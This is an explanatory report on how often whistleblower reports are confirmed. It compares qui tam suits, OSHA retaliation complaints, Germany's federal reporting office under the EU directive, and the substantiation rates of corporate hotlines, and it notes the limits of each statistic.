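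Heese's findings also suggest that the department screens cases, though not only for whether the claims are true. The department was more likely to intervene in cases with a higher chance of victory and larger expected proceeds, and it investigated those cases for longer. Heese concludes that the measures used to judge the department's performance influence its choices. The department may therefore decline a true claim because it involves a small sum or would be hard to prove.

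A factually correct claim can also fail on legal grounds. Courts may dismiss a suit because another relator filed first or because the information was already public. Since a 2016 Supreme Court decision, it has been harder to show that a false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. An employee could correctly report that a contractor broke a rule and still lose because the agency would have paid anyway.

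#### What happens to declined suits

Most declined suits never get a full hearing. In a random sample of 460 suits, Engstrom found that relators dropped about 60% of the declined ones with no sign of further litigation. At that rate, relators would drop about 45 of the 75 declined suits in the example above. Another 7 or 8 would produce a recovery, and the remaining 22 or so would fail after some litigation.

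The 45 abandoned suits are best classed as unresolved. Dropping a suit after a long government investigation is some evidence that the case was weak, but the relator may have run out of money or been unable to find a lawyer willing to continue. Only about 25 of the original 100 suits are contested and lost, including the 2 or 3 intervened cases that fail.

Even those 25 are not all refuted, because judges end many cases on legal grounds. Trials come closest to testing the facts, but they are rare. Mayrell found only 33 jury trials of qui tam suits in more than a decade of records. The department had declined to intervene in 28 of them, and the relators won money in just four of those 28. These trials cannot represent the hundreds of declined suits that ended earlier.

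According to Mayrell, declined suits had a 14% chance of an eventual recovery in their first year after unsealing, while those still going in the third or fourth year had a 27% chance. Weak suits probably drop out early. The law firm Cohen Milstein reports that one declined case ended with the drug company Biogen agreeing in 2022 to pay $900 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. That case is little guide to the average outcome, but it shows that the department can decline a very valuable claim.

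The department can have baseless suits dismissed but seldom does, so a declined suit that it allows to continue has not passed any test of merit. Engstrom found no dismissals obtained by the department in his sample of 460. A search of the full dataset turned up 30, nearly all for reasons such as an earlier suit about the same fraud or a risk to classified information. Li's *Revisiting the False Claims Act* (2025) likewise finds that the department rarely uses its powers over declined cases.

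The department may be getting stricter. *DOJ Announces Record Number of Qui Tams and Qui Tam Dismissals*, by a lawyer at Husch Blackwell, reports that a senior department official said it had dismissed 25 suits in 2025, compared with an average of about six a year under the Biden administration. Still, 25 is only about 2% of the number filed in fiscal 2025.

Recoveries are imperfect evidence too. Most are settlements, in which defendants usually admit nothing, and the Department of Justice describes the claims in most of its featured cases as "allegations only". About 40% of the qui tam recoveries in Mayrell's data were for $1 million or less, and a company might pay that much to avoid the cost of a long case.

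Intervention is a sign that government lawyers, after a long investigation, expect to win enough money to justify the work, so the claim is more likely to be true. A decision not to intervene is much weaker evidence that a claim is false, because the Justice Department has many other reasons to decline.

### Insiders and data miners

The success rates above come from suits that had ended by 2021. The record number of suits filed in fiscal 2025 may come from a different mix of people, including outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud and have never worked for the companies they sue.

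The Justice Department sorts new suits by the type of program involved, not by the relator's relationship to the defendant. In fiscal 2025, 458 suits concerned health care, 41 concerned defense and 798 were classed as "other". The "other" category grew by more than 200 suits in a year, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026), which accounts for most of the 317 additional suits.

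TAF Coalition reports that the department appears to attribute the growth in suits to data miners who use AI to look for fraud in public records. The department has encouraged this work through its FOCUS initiative, which prioritizes relators who use sophisticated technology to find fraud that would otherwise go undetected.

Insiders could have filed many of the additional suits, however. Morgan Lewis notes that the department had invited whistleblowers to report fraud involving cybersecurity, customs duties and diversity programs. The firm also suspects that many of the "other" suits concern the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave forgivable loans to small businesses during the pandemic. An employee could know that an employer had lied on a loan application, but a data miner could also find the lie by comparing records. Many of the new complaints are still under seal, so it is unknown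 how many came from insiders.

Older research suggests that data miners may win less often. They can file many similar suits, and *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012) found that repeat relators won less often than first-time relators, though they recovered more when they won. In Engstrom's later study, relators with at least one earlier suit were about 10 percentage points less likely to get the department to intervene. The rule against suits based on information that is already public may also block people who rely on public data.

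But outsiders are not always less accurate. Business competitors did quite well in Engstrom's data but won small sums, according to *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (2012), a blog post about the 2012 study. False statements on loan forms may also be easier to prove than complicated billing schemes. The department reported more than 200 settlements and judgments over pandemic fraud in fiscal 2025, averaging only a little over $1 million.

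The mix of insiders and data miners could change the overall success rate even if insiders' accuracy stayed the same. Suppose insiders file 1,000 suits and win 30% of them, and data miners file another 300. The overall rate falls to about 25% if the data miners win 10% of theirs, and rises to about 35% if they win 50%.

The typical wait for an outcome is about three years, so most suits filed in fiscal 2025 will not have one until about 2028. A change in the overall rate will then be weak evidence about employees who report their own employers, unless the department also publishes how many relators were insiders.

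## Retaliation complaints to OSHA

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, inspects workplaces and also investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws on subjects including trucking, food safety and securities fraud. Workers who file these complaints want help against an employer that punished them for speaking up, whereas federal disclosers, SEC tipsters and relators want the government to act on wrongdoing.

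In fiscal 2023, about 24% of the cases OSHA closed ended with a settlement or a finding for the worker. As with retaliation cases at OSC, neither outcome shows that the worker's original disclosure was true. OSHA's 2022 investigations manual gives the example of a roofer whose employer suspends her after she reports a lack of fall protection. Her whistleblower complaint is about the suspension, and the missing fall protection is a separate matter for safety inspectors.

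### From complaint to finding

A worker can complain orally or in writing, in any language, but the deadlines are short. A worker has 30 days from the alleged retaliation to file under the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), which accounts for about 70% of complaints. Most of the other laws allow 180 days, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers reports of corporate fraud.

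An investigator then screens the complaint, normally by interviewing the worker. The complaint must be on time, one of the 25 laws must cover both the worker and the employer, and the worker must allege every element of retaliation. Since March 2026, investigators have been able to skip the interview and close a complaint that is plainly late, falls outside all the laws, or describes a safety problem but no retaliation. The worker has 15 days to object, according to the federal directive reproduced in the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure Procedures* (2026).

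If a complaint fails after an interview, OSHA asks the worker to agree to close it. If the worker refuses, OSHA dockets the complaint (opens a formal case) and immediately dismisses it so that the worker can appeal. The published dismissals therefore include some complaints that OSHA never investigated.

Most complaints never become formal cases. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352, or 24% of that number. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, found that of 1,744 COVID-related complaints filed between April and early August 2020, OSHA docketed 20% and closed or dismissed 54% without an investigation. OSHA refers some of the complaints it does not docket to states that run their own workplace safety programs. Those states completed 1,279 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025.

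Once OSHA dockets a case, the employer submits its account and the worker can reply. Investigators review documents, may interview witnesses, and sometimes try mediation, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. They look for "reasonable cause" to believe that the employer retaliated illegally, a somewhat lower standard than the preponderance of the evidence, which applies at a later hearing. If they find it, OSHA records the case as having merit.

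The next step depends on the law involved. Under the OSH Act, Labor Department lawyers decide whether to sue the employer, and workers cannot sue on their own (OSHA, 2025). If OSHA dismisses a complaint, the worker can only ask OSHA's national office to review the decision. Under most of the other laws, the losing side can take the case to an administrative law judge in the Labor Department, who considers it from scratch. Further appeals go to the department's review board and then usually to a federal appeals court. Many of these laws also have a "kick-out" provision, which lets the worker move the case to a federal trial court if the department takes too long to reach a final decision.

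Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House proposed moving most of this work to an expanded Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, leaving OSHA with only OSH Act complaints. The article also reports that the plan depends on Congress, which had resisted similar budget cuts a year earlier. The directives listed in OSHA's *Policy Documents* show that its whistleblower office was still starting new pilot projects in August.

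### Outcomes in fiscal 2023

The newest official breakdown of outcomes is for fiscal 2023, which was still the latest year on OSHA's statistics page in May 2026. OSHA completed 3,245 investigations in fiscal 2025, according to its budget documents, which don't give the outcomes. The table shows the fiscal 2023 outcomes for all of the laws together and for Sarbanes-Oxley alone.

| Outcome | All laws | Share | Sarbanes-Oxley | Share |
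|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 23 | 0.6% | 2 | 2% |
| Settlement | 868 | 24% | 17 | 15% |
| Dismissal | 2,154 | 59% | 73 | 64% |
| Withdrawal | 562 | 15% | 10 | 9% |
| Kick-out to court | 42 | 1% | 12 | 11% |
| Total | 3,649 | | 114 | |

OSHA counts both merit findings and settlements as positive outcomes for the worker. There were 891 positive outcomes in fiscal 2023, or 24% of all determinations, and 97% of them were settlements. The combined share stayed between 24% and 27% every year from fiscal 2018 to 2023, and it was about 25% in 2014, according to counts reported by the trade publication Safety News Alert. Merit findings, however, fell from 2% of determinations in 2014 to 0.6% in 2023.

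Settlements and withdrawals are as ambiguous here as in qui tam suits, and OSHA's totals do not include the amounts that employers paid. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how one counts these cases. The last two rows below cover all complaints received and assume that OSHA docketed 24% of them in fiscal 2023, as it did in 2025.

| Calculation for fiscal 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Positive outcomes, of all determinations | 24% |
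| The same, leaving out withdrawals | 29% |
| The same, counting every withdrawal as a success | 40% |
| Merit findings, of merit findings and dismissals only | 1.1% |
| Positive outcomes, of all complaints received | about 6% |
| Merit findings, of all complaints received | about 0.15% |

OSHA's Sarbanes-Oxley table also does not show who won the cases that workers took to federal court. Workers had positive outcomes in 19 of the 114 cases, or 17%, and took another 12 to federal court. If they won all 12, the rate of positive outcomes would be 27%.

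### What a worker has to prove

A retaliation claim has four elements. The worker must have done something the law protects, such as reporting a hazard to a manager or a regulator. The employer must have known or suspected that the worker did so. The employer must have done something that could discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up, such as firing, demoting or threatening the worker. The worker's protected activity must have helped cause that action.

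These elements generally do not require the report to be correct, because these laws, like the one for federal employees, protect a reasonable, good-faith belief. OSHA's manual gives one exception, for a truck driver who refuses to drive because the trip would violate a safety regulation. The driver must show that the trip would in fact have violated it. A driver who wins on that ground was therefore right about the violation, but OSHA's published totals do not separate these cases from other trucking complaints.

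Causation is harder to prove under some laws than others. The three tests are:

| Test | Main laws | What the worker must show | How the employer can still win |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | OSH Act | The employer would not have acted without the report | By showing that it would have acted anyway |
| Motivating factor | Six environmental laws | The report was a substantial factor | By showing that it more likely than not would have acted anyway |
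| Contributing factor | Sarbanes-Oxley and most others | The report affected the decision in some way | By showing with clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |

Suppose a company fires an employee who has reported a problem and is also often late. If the company would have fired anyone with that attendance record, the employee loses under the OSH Act. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee can win if the report played even a small part in the firing, unless the company has strong proof that it would have fired the employee for lateness alone.

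The Supreme Court clarified the contributing-factor test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant reports that were supposed to be independent. UBS fired him soon afterward. He complained to the Labor Department, then moved the case to federal court, where a jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray needed to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower must show that the report contributed to the employer's decision but does not have to prove retaliatory intent.

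In 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had described a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect" the decision, which the court considered too broad. OSHA's manual defines a contributing factor in nearly the same words the judge used.

An easier legal test does not by itself produce a higher success rate. The OSH Act has the strictest test, yet 27% of its cases had a positive outcome from fiscal 2018 to 2023, compared with 21% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases. The two laws attract different kinds of workers and disputes, and workers take about one in nine Sarbanes-Oxley cases to court before OSHA finishes.

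### Why early Sarbanes-Oxley complainants lost

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and many scholars expected its whistleblower protections to be unusually strong. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly investigated why so few workers won. He collected every OSHA decision on complaints filed during the law's first three years, along with judges' decisions through June 1, 2006, more than 700 in all. He and a team of law students recorded each outcome and the reasons given for it. Using every decision avoided the bias of studies that cover only published ones.

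Of 491 workers who complained to OSHA, 361 received a decision, and OSHA ruled in favor of 13 of them (3.6%). Another 57 settled while their cases were at OSHA, so about 14% of the 491 had a positive outcome by OSHA's current definition. Administrative law judges ruled in favor of workers in 6 of the 93 cases they decided (6.5%).

Moberly's most useful results are about why complainants lost. The table shows the main reasons as shares of the decisions in which he could identify a specific reason. Some decisions gave several.

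| Reason the worker lost | OSHA (324 decisions) | Judges (83 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Filed too late | 19% | 34% |
| Law did not cover the employer | 15% | 29% |
| Law did not protect the activity | 18% | 24% |
| No reasonable belief in a violation | 6% | 14% |
| Report did not contribute to the employer's action | 35% | 22% |
| Employer proved that it would have acted anyway | 12% | 14% |

Legal technicalities accounted for much of the low win rate. Judges often ruled that the law did not protect people who worked for a private subsidiary of a publicly traded company. Judges and the review board also rejected complaints from workers who had reported fraud in general rather than fraud against shareholders. In one case, an employee delayed filing during settlement talks because the employer had promised not to object, but the judge still dismissed the complaint as late.

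Moberly also argues that OSHA misapplied the causation test. Among cases that met the other legal requirements, workers won 11% at OSHA and 56% before judges. This is at most weak evidence of misapplication, because the judges' figure appears to come from five wins in nine cases, and those nine may have been stronger, since they had passed more rounds of review.

Moberly says directly that his study cannot show how many of the complaints deserved to win. Settlements may have removed the strongest cases before a decision, while withdrawals may have removed the weakest. The 3.6% win rate is therefore compatible with the complaints being strong or weak overall.

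The rate of formal findings in workers' favor improved little in later years. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported that the Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066 by June 2010, a win rate of 2.3%. Worker advocates blamed the department for the low rate, but corporate defense lawyers attributed it to the complaints themselves. From fiscal 2018 to 2023, OSHA made 9 merit findings and 466 dismissals, a win rate of 1.9%, even though Congress had by then extended the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days, as Moberly had recommended.

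Settlements did become more common. Counting them, 21% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases in those six years ended well for the worker, up from 14% in Moberly's sample. In *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, a review written ten years after the law passed, Moberly also credits the law with setting off a decade of broader legal protection for whistleblowers.

### Losing when right, winning when wrong

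None of these rates measures how often whistleblowers are right. Suppose a roofer reports missing fall protection on Monday and her employer suspends her on Friday.

A worker might report that a crew had no fall protection and then be suspended. Safety inspectors confirm the hazard, but the employer's records show that it decided on the suspension a week before her report because she had missed several shifts. OSHA would dismiss her retaliation complaint even though she was right about the hazard. It would also dismiss the complaint if her attendance were perfect but she filed a day after the 30-day deadline without a valid excuse.

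In another version, inspectors find that the crew did have proper safety lines, on a part of the roof she could not see. Her mistake was reasonable, and the foreman messaged her that he was suspending her for calling OSHA. She wins her retaliation complaint even though she was wrong about the hazard.

If the accuracy of a disclosure makes no difference to the outcome of a complaint, the overall success rate can't be used to estimate how many disclosures were accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 complainants made accurate disclosures. With a 24% success rate, about 19 of those 80 would succeed, along with about 5 of the 20 who were mistaken. If only 20 of the 100 had been accurate, the success rate would still be 24%.

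In practice, an accurate report probably helps the worker somewhat. A confirmed hazard makes it easier to prove that the worker's belief was reasonable, and an employer with something to hide may settle sooner. But accuracy seems to have little effect on formal decisions. In Moberly's data, OSHA cited the lack of a reasonable belief in only 18 of the 324 cases that workers lost. Those 18 workers may still have been right, since a report can be accurate even if the worker lacked good grounds for it at the time.

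Measuring the accuracy of disclosures would require matching each retaliation case with what inspectors or regulators found about the underlying problem. OSHA's investigators pass allegations about hazards to the appropriate safety office, and in aviation a second agency examines the safety concern itself. But outsiders cannot match the files for most complaints, because OSHA restricts access to individual case records and releases only totals for each law (OSHA, 2021).

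## Reports under the EU Whistleblower Directive

OSHA's records rarely show whether a worker's original disclosure was accurate. In the European Union, national authorities must follow up on the original disclosure and tell the whistleblower the result, so their records should be more useful. But no one can yet calculate an EU-wide substantiation rate, because countries count different things and EU law does not require a separate count of confirmed reports.

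Germany's federal reporting office passed on about 15% of the reports it received in its first 18 months. By early 2025 it had learned how 50 of the resulting investigations ended. Only one had led to a penalty, but most of the other reports are unresolved, and few investigators had shown that a report was false.

### What the directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) required member states to write its rules into national law by December 2021. It covers breaches of EU law in areas such as public procurement, product safety, nuclear safety, the environment and data protection. The EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act, and member states may add other subjects. The directive protects employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, former staff and job applicants who learned of a breach through their work.

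Private organizations with at least 50 workers, and most public bodies, must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and three more months to explain what they are doing about it. Workers can report to a national authority whether or not they have tried the internal channel. The authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases, and must later tell the worker the final outcome of any investigation.

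An authority that receives a report outside its powers must pass it to the right authority. A true report should therefore not fail just because the worker chose the wrong office, as it can at OSC. National law may let authorities close reports about clearly minor breaches, even accurate ones. It may also let them close repeated reports that contain nothing new, which would help with filers like the two who sent the SEC thousands of tips.

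The directive sets stricter conditions for going public. It protects a person who has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit. It also protects someone who has reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for instance because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

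As under the US laws, workers are protected, whichever reporting route they use, only if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. Someone who passes on a rumor without good grounds can lose protection, but the directive requires penalties only for people who knowingly report false information.

The directive gives workers more protection in retaliation cases than the laws OSHA enforces. Once a worker shows they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove it had good reasons for its actions, so workers should win more often under this rule.

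### Yearly statistics and the Commission's evaluation

Article 27 of the directive requires each member state to send the European Commission annual figures on the number of reports that authorities received, the number of resulting investigations and proceedings with their outcomes, and, where known, the financial damage and the money recovered. The duty applies only if the figures "are available at a central level", so a country whose regulators each keep their own records can comply while sending very little.

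These figures also leave out internal reports and public disclosures. The gap is large because most workers who report wrongdoing prefer to do so internally, according to the research reviewed in Kölbel (2025), *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes*. Slovenia collects more than the directive asks for. Its anti-corruption commission requires external authorities and organizations with internal channels to send data on all reports by March 1 each year, according to a notice on its page *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*.

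The term "outcomes" is also vague. The directive does not define a confirmed report, and its definition of "follow-up" includes closing the case, so an authority could follow up on every report it receives without confirming any.

The Commission published its first assessment in July 2024. It found that every member state had put the directive's main provisions into law but that those laws fell short in several critical areas, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*. In April 2026 the network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* still listed none of the 27 countries as fully compliant.

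The Commission missed its December 17, 2025 deadline for a fuller evaluation, which has to take the yearly statistics into account. Its consultation ran from January 28 to April 22, 2026, according to PwC Plus' *Whistleblower Protection Directive*. In June, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, described the evaluation as still in progress (EESC, 2026). After visiting five countries, the committee concluded in its own *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that the laws had generally improved matters but that major gaps remained in practice.

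These assessments cover laws and procedures and do not show how often reports are true. In *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, the Whistleblowing International Network calls on the EU to publish each country's Article 27 data every year, which suggests that the figures are not routinely public. National governments are also conducting reviews. In November 2026 the Dutch government sent parliament an outside evaluation of the country's House for Whistleblowers from 2020 to 2025 (*Zbo-evaluatie Huis voor Klokkenluiders*, 2026). The evaluation examines the House's effectiveness, efficiency and governance.

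### German reports from receipt to referral

Germany's main external channel is the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes, a reporting office that opened in July 2023 within the Federal Office of Justice. It had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff in early 2025. The office screens reports but leaves investigations to others, so it resembles OSC's disclosure unit more than the SEC.

The Externe Meldestelle des Bundes received 410 reports in the second half of 2023, 1,802 in 2024 and more than 1,400 in the first half of 2025, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025). In 2024 it passed 71 cases to prosecutors and 143 to other authorities, such as tax, customs and workplace safety agencies. Another 23 cases led to internal investigations at the organization concerned. These total 237 cases, or 13% of the number of reports received that year. The true share may be a little lower,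 because staff sometimes send one report to several authorities.

The office gave Kölbel, a professor at LMU Munich, more detailed statistics on all 2,212 reports from its first 18 months. Its staff also filled in a longer questionnaire on every seventh report, 272 in all, and he interviewed seven staff members. The statistics group reports by when they arrived and show their status on February 28, 2025. OSC publishes no comparable breakdown.

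| Reports received | Number | Passed to prosecutors, another authority or the employer | Known to have led to an official investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 410 | 100 (24%) | 43 (10%) |
| January–June 2024 | 744 | 130 (17%) | 47 (6%) |
| July–December 2024 | 1,058 | 112 (11%) | 25 (2%) |
| All | 2,212 | 342 (15%) | 115 (5%) |

(The percentages are calculated from Kölbel's counts and treat each referral as a separate report. His totals for 2024 differ slightly from those in the annual report.)

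The falling percentages do not show that reports got worse, because staff had recorded no closure for 862 of the 1,058 newest reports. They were still working on these or waiting for news from another authority. In the oldest group, which is the best guide, 24% of reports were passed on and 10% are known to have led to an investigation. Even in that group, 152 of the 410 reports had no recorded closure after at least 14 months, so both shares could still rise.

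### Why staff closed most reports

By the cutoff date, staff had made a decision on 1,159 reports and had closed 807 of them (70%) without passing them on. The data give a specific reason for 718 closures:

| Reason for closure | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope of the law | 543 | 76% |
| Too little substance | 122 | 17% |
| Withdrawn | 46 | 6% |
| Other specific reasons | 7 | 1% |

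Most of the reports outside the law's scope came from people with no work connection to the problem, who had noticed it online, in their neighborhood or in daily life. For example, if someone reports a company for dumping waste near their home, the office has to close the report even if it is correct, because the person did not learn of the dumping through work.

The 122 closures for lack of substance come closer to a judgment on the merits. German law doesn't define the test, so the office wrote its own. A report must give the responsible authority enough leads to investigate, so a vague report fails even if it is true. Staff told Kölbel that they also rely on experience and gut feeling. They apply the test more leniently to serious allegations and more strictly if the authority that would receive the case is known to be demanding.

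Staff also close some reports that pass the test. If a case file could reveal the discloser's identity, and the discloser does not accept that risk or does not answer messages, the office usually does not pass the report on. It makes exceptions for serious problems that affect many people. Some of the closed reports may well be accurate, since the people who are easiest to identify are often those who know things that few of their colleagues know.

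This problem could grow, because anonymous reports rose from 40% of the total in late 2023 to 71% a year later. Some prosecutors hesitate to investigate if they cannot question the person who made the report. However, Kölbel found no statistically significant link in his sample between anonymity and whether the office passed on a report.

Staff passed on reports of apparent crimes much more often than the average report. They had finished with 56 of the 76 sampled reports that seemed at first to describe a crime. They passed on 30 of the 56 (54%), including 21 to prosecutors, and closed 16 as out of scope or too thin. The other 10 had other outcomes.

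### What investigators found

The office learned only some of the results of the cases it passed on. The table covers all 18 months.

| | Prosecutors | Other authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Cases passed on | 108 | 190 |
| Investigation opened | 48 | 67 |
| No investigation opened | 19 | 13 |
| Not known | 41 | 110 |
| **Investigations known to have ended** | **25** | **25** |
| Lack of evidence | 22 | 5 |
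| Other reasons | 2 | 13 |
| Court case | 0 | 0 |
| Fine or other penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Other result | 1 | 6 |

Prosecutors and other authorities told the office what they had decided in 147 cases, and in 115 of these (78%) they had opened an investigation. This suggests that the office's screening works reasonably well. The cases without a reply may be different, though, and secrecy rules prevent some agencies, particularly tax offices, from replying at all.

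One of the 50 completed investigations (2%) ended with a penalty, and seven more had an "other result". Together they make up 16%, compared with 66% of reported findings at OSC. The two offices record different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that German whistleblowers are less accurate. OSC counts confirmed allegations even if the agency punishes nobody, while the German office has no category for confirmed breaches.

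That omission probably hides some accurate reports. If inspectors find a blocked fire exit and the company clears it, the case may end without a fine. The Externe Meldestelle des Bundes describes inspections where authorities had violations corrected after reports about workplace safety, fire protection and food hygiene, but it does not count them. Kölbel's data could include these cases under "other result" or even "other reasons".

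The prosecutors' results look worse. Of the 25 investigations with known results, 22 were dropped for lack of evidence and none led to charges. But criminal cases need stronger proof than an agency's reply to OSC, and prosecutors often receive only a summary from which the office has removed identifying details. Prosecutors can also drop a weak case faster than they can bring a strong one to court, and nearly half of the criminal investigations had no known result. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the absence of charges would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

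Like the new office, whistleblower systems run by German and Austrian police had a low yield. Earlier evaluations cited by Kölbel found that only a small share of reports led to criminal investigations and an even smaller share to penalties.

### Who reports, and about what

Current and former employees sent 61% of the German reports, and people with no work connection sent 20%. Unlike the SEC's published figures, the German data allow a rough comparison of insiders and outsiders. In the sample, employees' reports were significantly more likely to describe something punishable, and the office was more likely to pass them on.

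Some of that difference comes from the law, which requires the office to close reports from people without a work connection. The difference in subject matter is better evidence, since staff judged whether a report described a punishable offense separately from whether the sender qualified. But they were judging allegations, and no one has published confirmation rates for the two groups.

Most of the problems were fairly small. Staff thought 208 of the sampled reports mattered to people other than the discloser, but rated the wider importance of only 13 of those as high. In interviews, they said they had not yet received a report of serious crime, and that the more serious cases often involved repeated violations of working-time or data protection rules. They also said plainly malicious reports were very rare, though a carefully written false report might not look malicious at this stage.

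### Why national figures do not add up

Even within Germany, the definition of a report has changed. In October 2024 the office began recording messages as requests for advice if they obviously fell outside the law's scope because the sender had no work connection. Recorded requests for advice rose from about 50 a month to 124, and Kölbel attributes the increase entirely to this change. The Commission's definition is narrower still, since it wants figures only for reports from people the directive covers.

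The referral rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 342 referrals equal 15% of all 2,212 reports, 19% after removing the 448 from people with no work connection, and about 30% of the reports that staff had finished screening. If one country published the first figure and another the last, the second country's whistleblowers would appear twice as reliable.

The range of laws covered also matters. Germany's whistleblower law covers all criminal offenses and many workplace safety rules, which the directive does not require. Staff filed 1,204 of the 2,212 reports (54%) under workplace health and safety or "other violations", a category made up mostly of ordinary crimes. Only about 9% were in the main categories that match the directive's own list, such as data protection, the environment and public procurement. A country that covered only the directive's list might count far fewer reports,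 with a different mix of easy and difficult cases.

Countries also divide the work differently, and Germany splits it among several authorities. Reports about financial markets go to BaFin, the financial regulator, and those about competition go to the Federal Cartel Office. In earlier years BaFin received well over 1,000 reports annually and the cartel office several hundred. The 2,212 reports include those made to either regulator only if the regulator forwarded them. Both regulators can investigate companies in their own fields, so they don't need another authority to tell them how a case ended. Workers can also go straight to the police or another regulator, and the federal office's figures omit those reports too.

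In the UK, which has left the EU, the Financial Conduct Authority sorts closed whistleblower reports by the action it took. This method counts responses short of a fine, such as a correction at the company, which the German categories can hide. But a regulator may question a company over a report that proves wrong, or take no action on an accurate report about a minor breach. The share of reports that led to action could therefore be higher or lower than the share that were true.

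## Reports to company hotlines, by type of report and reporter

The EU's yearly statistics leave out reports that workers make inside their own organizations. Companies receive millions of these internal reports a year, enough to compare outcomes by subject and type of reporter. Few government programs publish those breakdowns.

In the largest dataset, the typical organization substantiates 44% of the reports on which it reaches a finding. In a survey of Australian companies, companies substantiated 24% on average. Both figures come from companies judging reports about themselves, so they are less informative than the differences between groups, such as named and anonymous reporters.

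### How a company reaches a finding

An employee can report by web form, phone or email, or by talking to a manager. The company decides whether the report belongs in its whistleblower program, assigns an investigator (often from human resources or the legal department) and records a finding.

The threshold for that finding varies. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2025) defines a substantiated disclosure as one that the company investigated and found likely to be true. NAVEX, which sells hotline software, includes reports that are only partly correct. It also leaves out cases that a company closed for insufficient information, which raises the rate. If a company receives 100 reports, confirms 24, rejects 31 and closes 45 for lack of information, it has confirmed 24% of its reports, but its rate by NAVEX's method is 44%.

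Companies have reasons to substantiate too many reports of some types and too few of others. A company is the victim when an employee steals from it, so it wants to know, but a finding that a manager discriminated against an employee could help that employee sue. Hiring an outside investigator might reduce this bias, but ASIC found no significant difference in substantiation rates between companies that outsourced investigations and those that did not, after controlling for company size. This is only weak evidence that in-house investigations are unbiased, because companies also choose and pay the outside investigators.

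### The Australian survey

The 134 companies that responded to ASIC received 8,095 disclosures in the year to June 2025. They classed 39% of these as "in scope", meaning that the law protected the person who made them. The rest included personal grievances and comments on how the company was run. On average, companies substantiated 24% of the in-scope disclosures they investigated. If that rate applied to all in-scope disclosures, about 760 would be substantiated, or 9% of everything received. This estimate is rough because 13 companies received nearly three quarters of the disclosures, and their rates may have differed from the average.

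Substantiation rates varied widely between companies. Among the 40 or so with at least five in-scope disclosures, nine substantiated 10% or less and four substantiated more than half. Some of that spread is chance, since one substantiated disclosure changes the rate by 20 percentage points at a company with five. But companies with more than 5,000 employees averaged 29%, compared with 17% for smaller ones. Companies whose legal team investigated averaged 39%, compared with 26% where human resources did.

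Companies that finished investigations in less than three weeks had an average substantiation rate of 15%, while slower groups averaged between 26% and 33%. Hurried investigators may miss wrongdoing, or weak reports may take less time to dismiss. The fast group had only four companies, so the difference is weak evidence at best. ASIC also accepted approximate figures and did not verify any of them.

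### NAVEX's benchmark

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees. NAVEX calculates a substantiation rate for each organization and takes the median, so an organization with 20 reports counts as much as one with 20,000. The median was 44%, down from 46% the year before. The middle half of organizations had rates between 28% and 62%, and the lowest tenth had rates of 8% or below.

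The sample is large but not representative, because it includes only NAVEX customers that received at least ten reports in the year. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines produce useful information.

For individual subjects, NAVEX pools the reports from all organizations, so these rates are not medians and large companies have more influence on them. The table shows some of these rates.

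| Type of report, 2025 | Substantiation rate | Share made anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% | 7% |
| Insider trading | 79% | 30% |
| Misuse or theft of company assets | 74% | 21% |
| Data privacy | 74% | 8% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% | 18% |
| Health and safety | 64% | 30% |
| Workplace civility | 48% | 43% |
| Accounting and auditing | 46% | 29% |
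| Harassment | 45% | 41% |
| Bribery and corruption | 40% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 32% | 40% |
| Retaliation | 16% | 31% |

These differences probably depend most on how easily an investigator can check the claim. A missing machine guard or a misdirected email leaves physical or electronic evidence, while discrimination and retaliation depend on a manager's motive. Self-interest also explains some of the pattern, since companies confirm most reports of theft, where they are the victim, and few reports of discrimination or retaliation, where they may be liable. But they also confirm most reports about data privacy and safety, which can lead to fines. The 83% rate for imminent threats covers dangers such as a threatened assault, which colleagues can often witness, and not predictions that a product will be dangerous.

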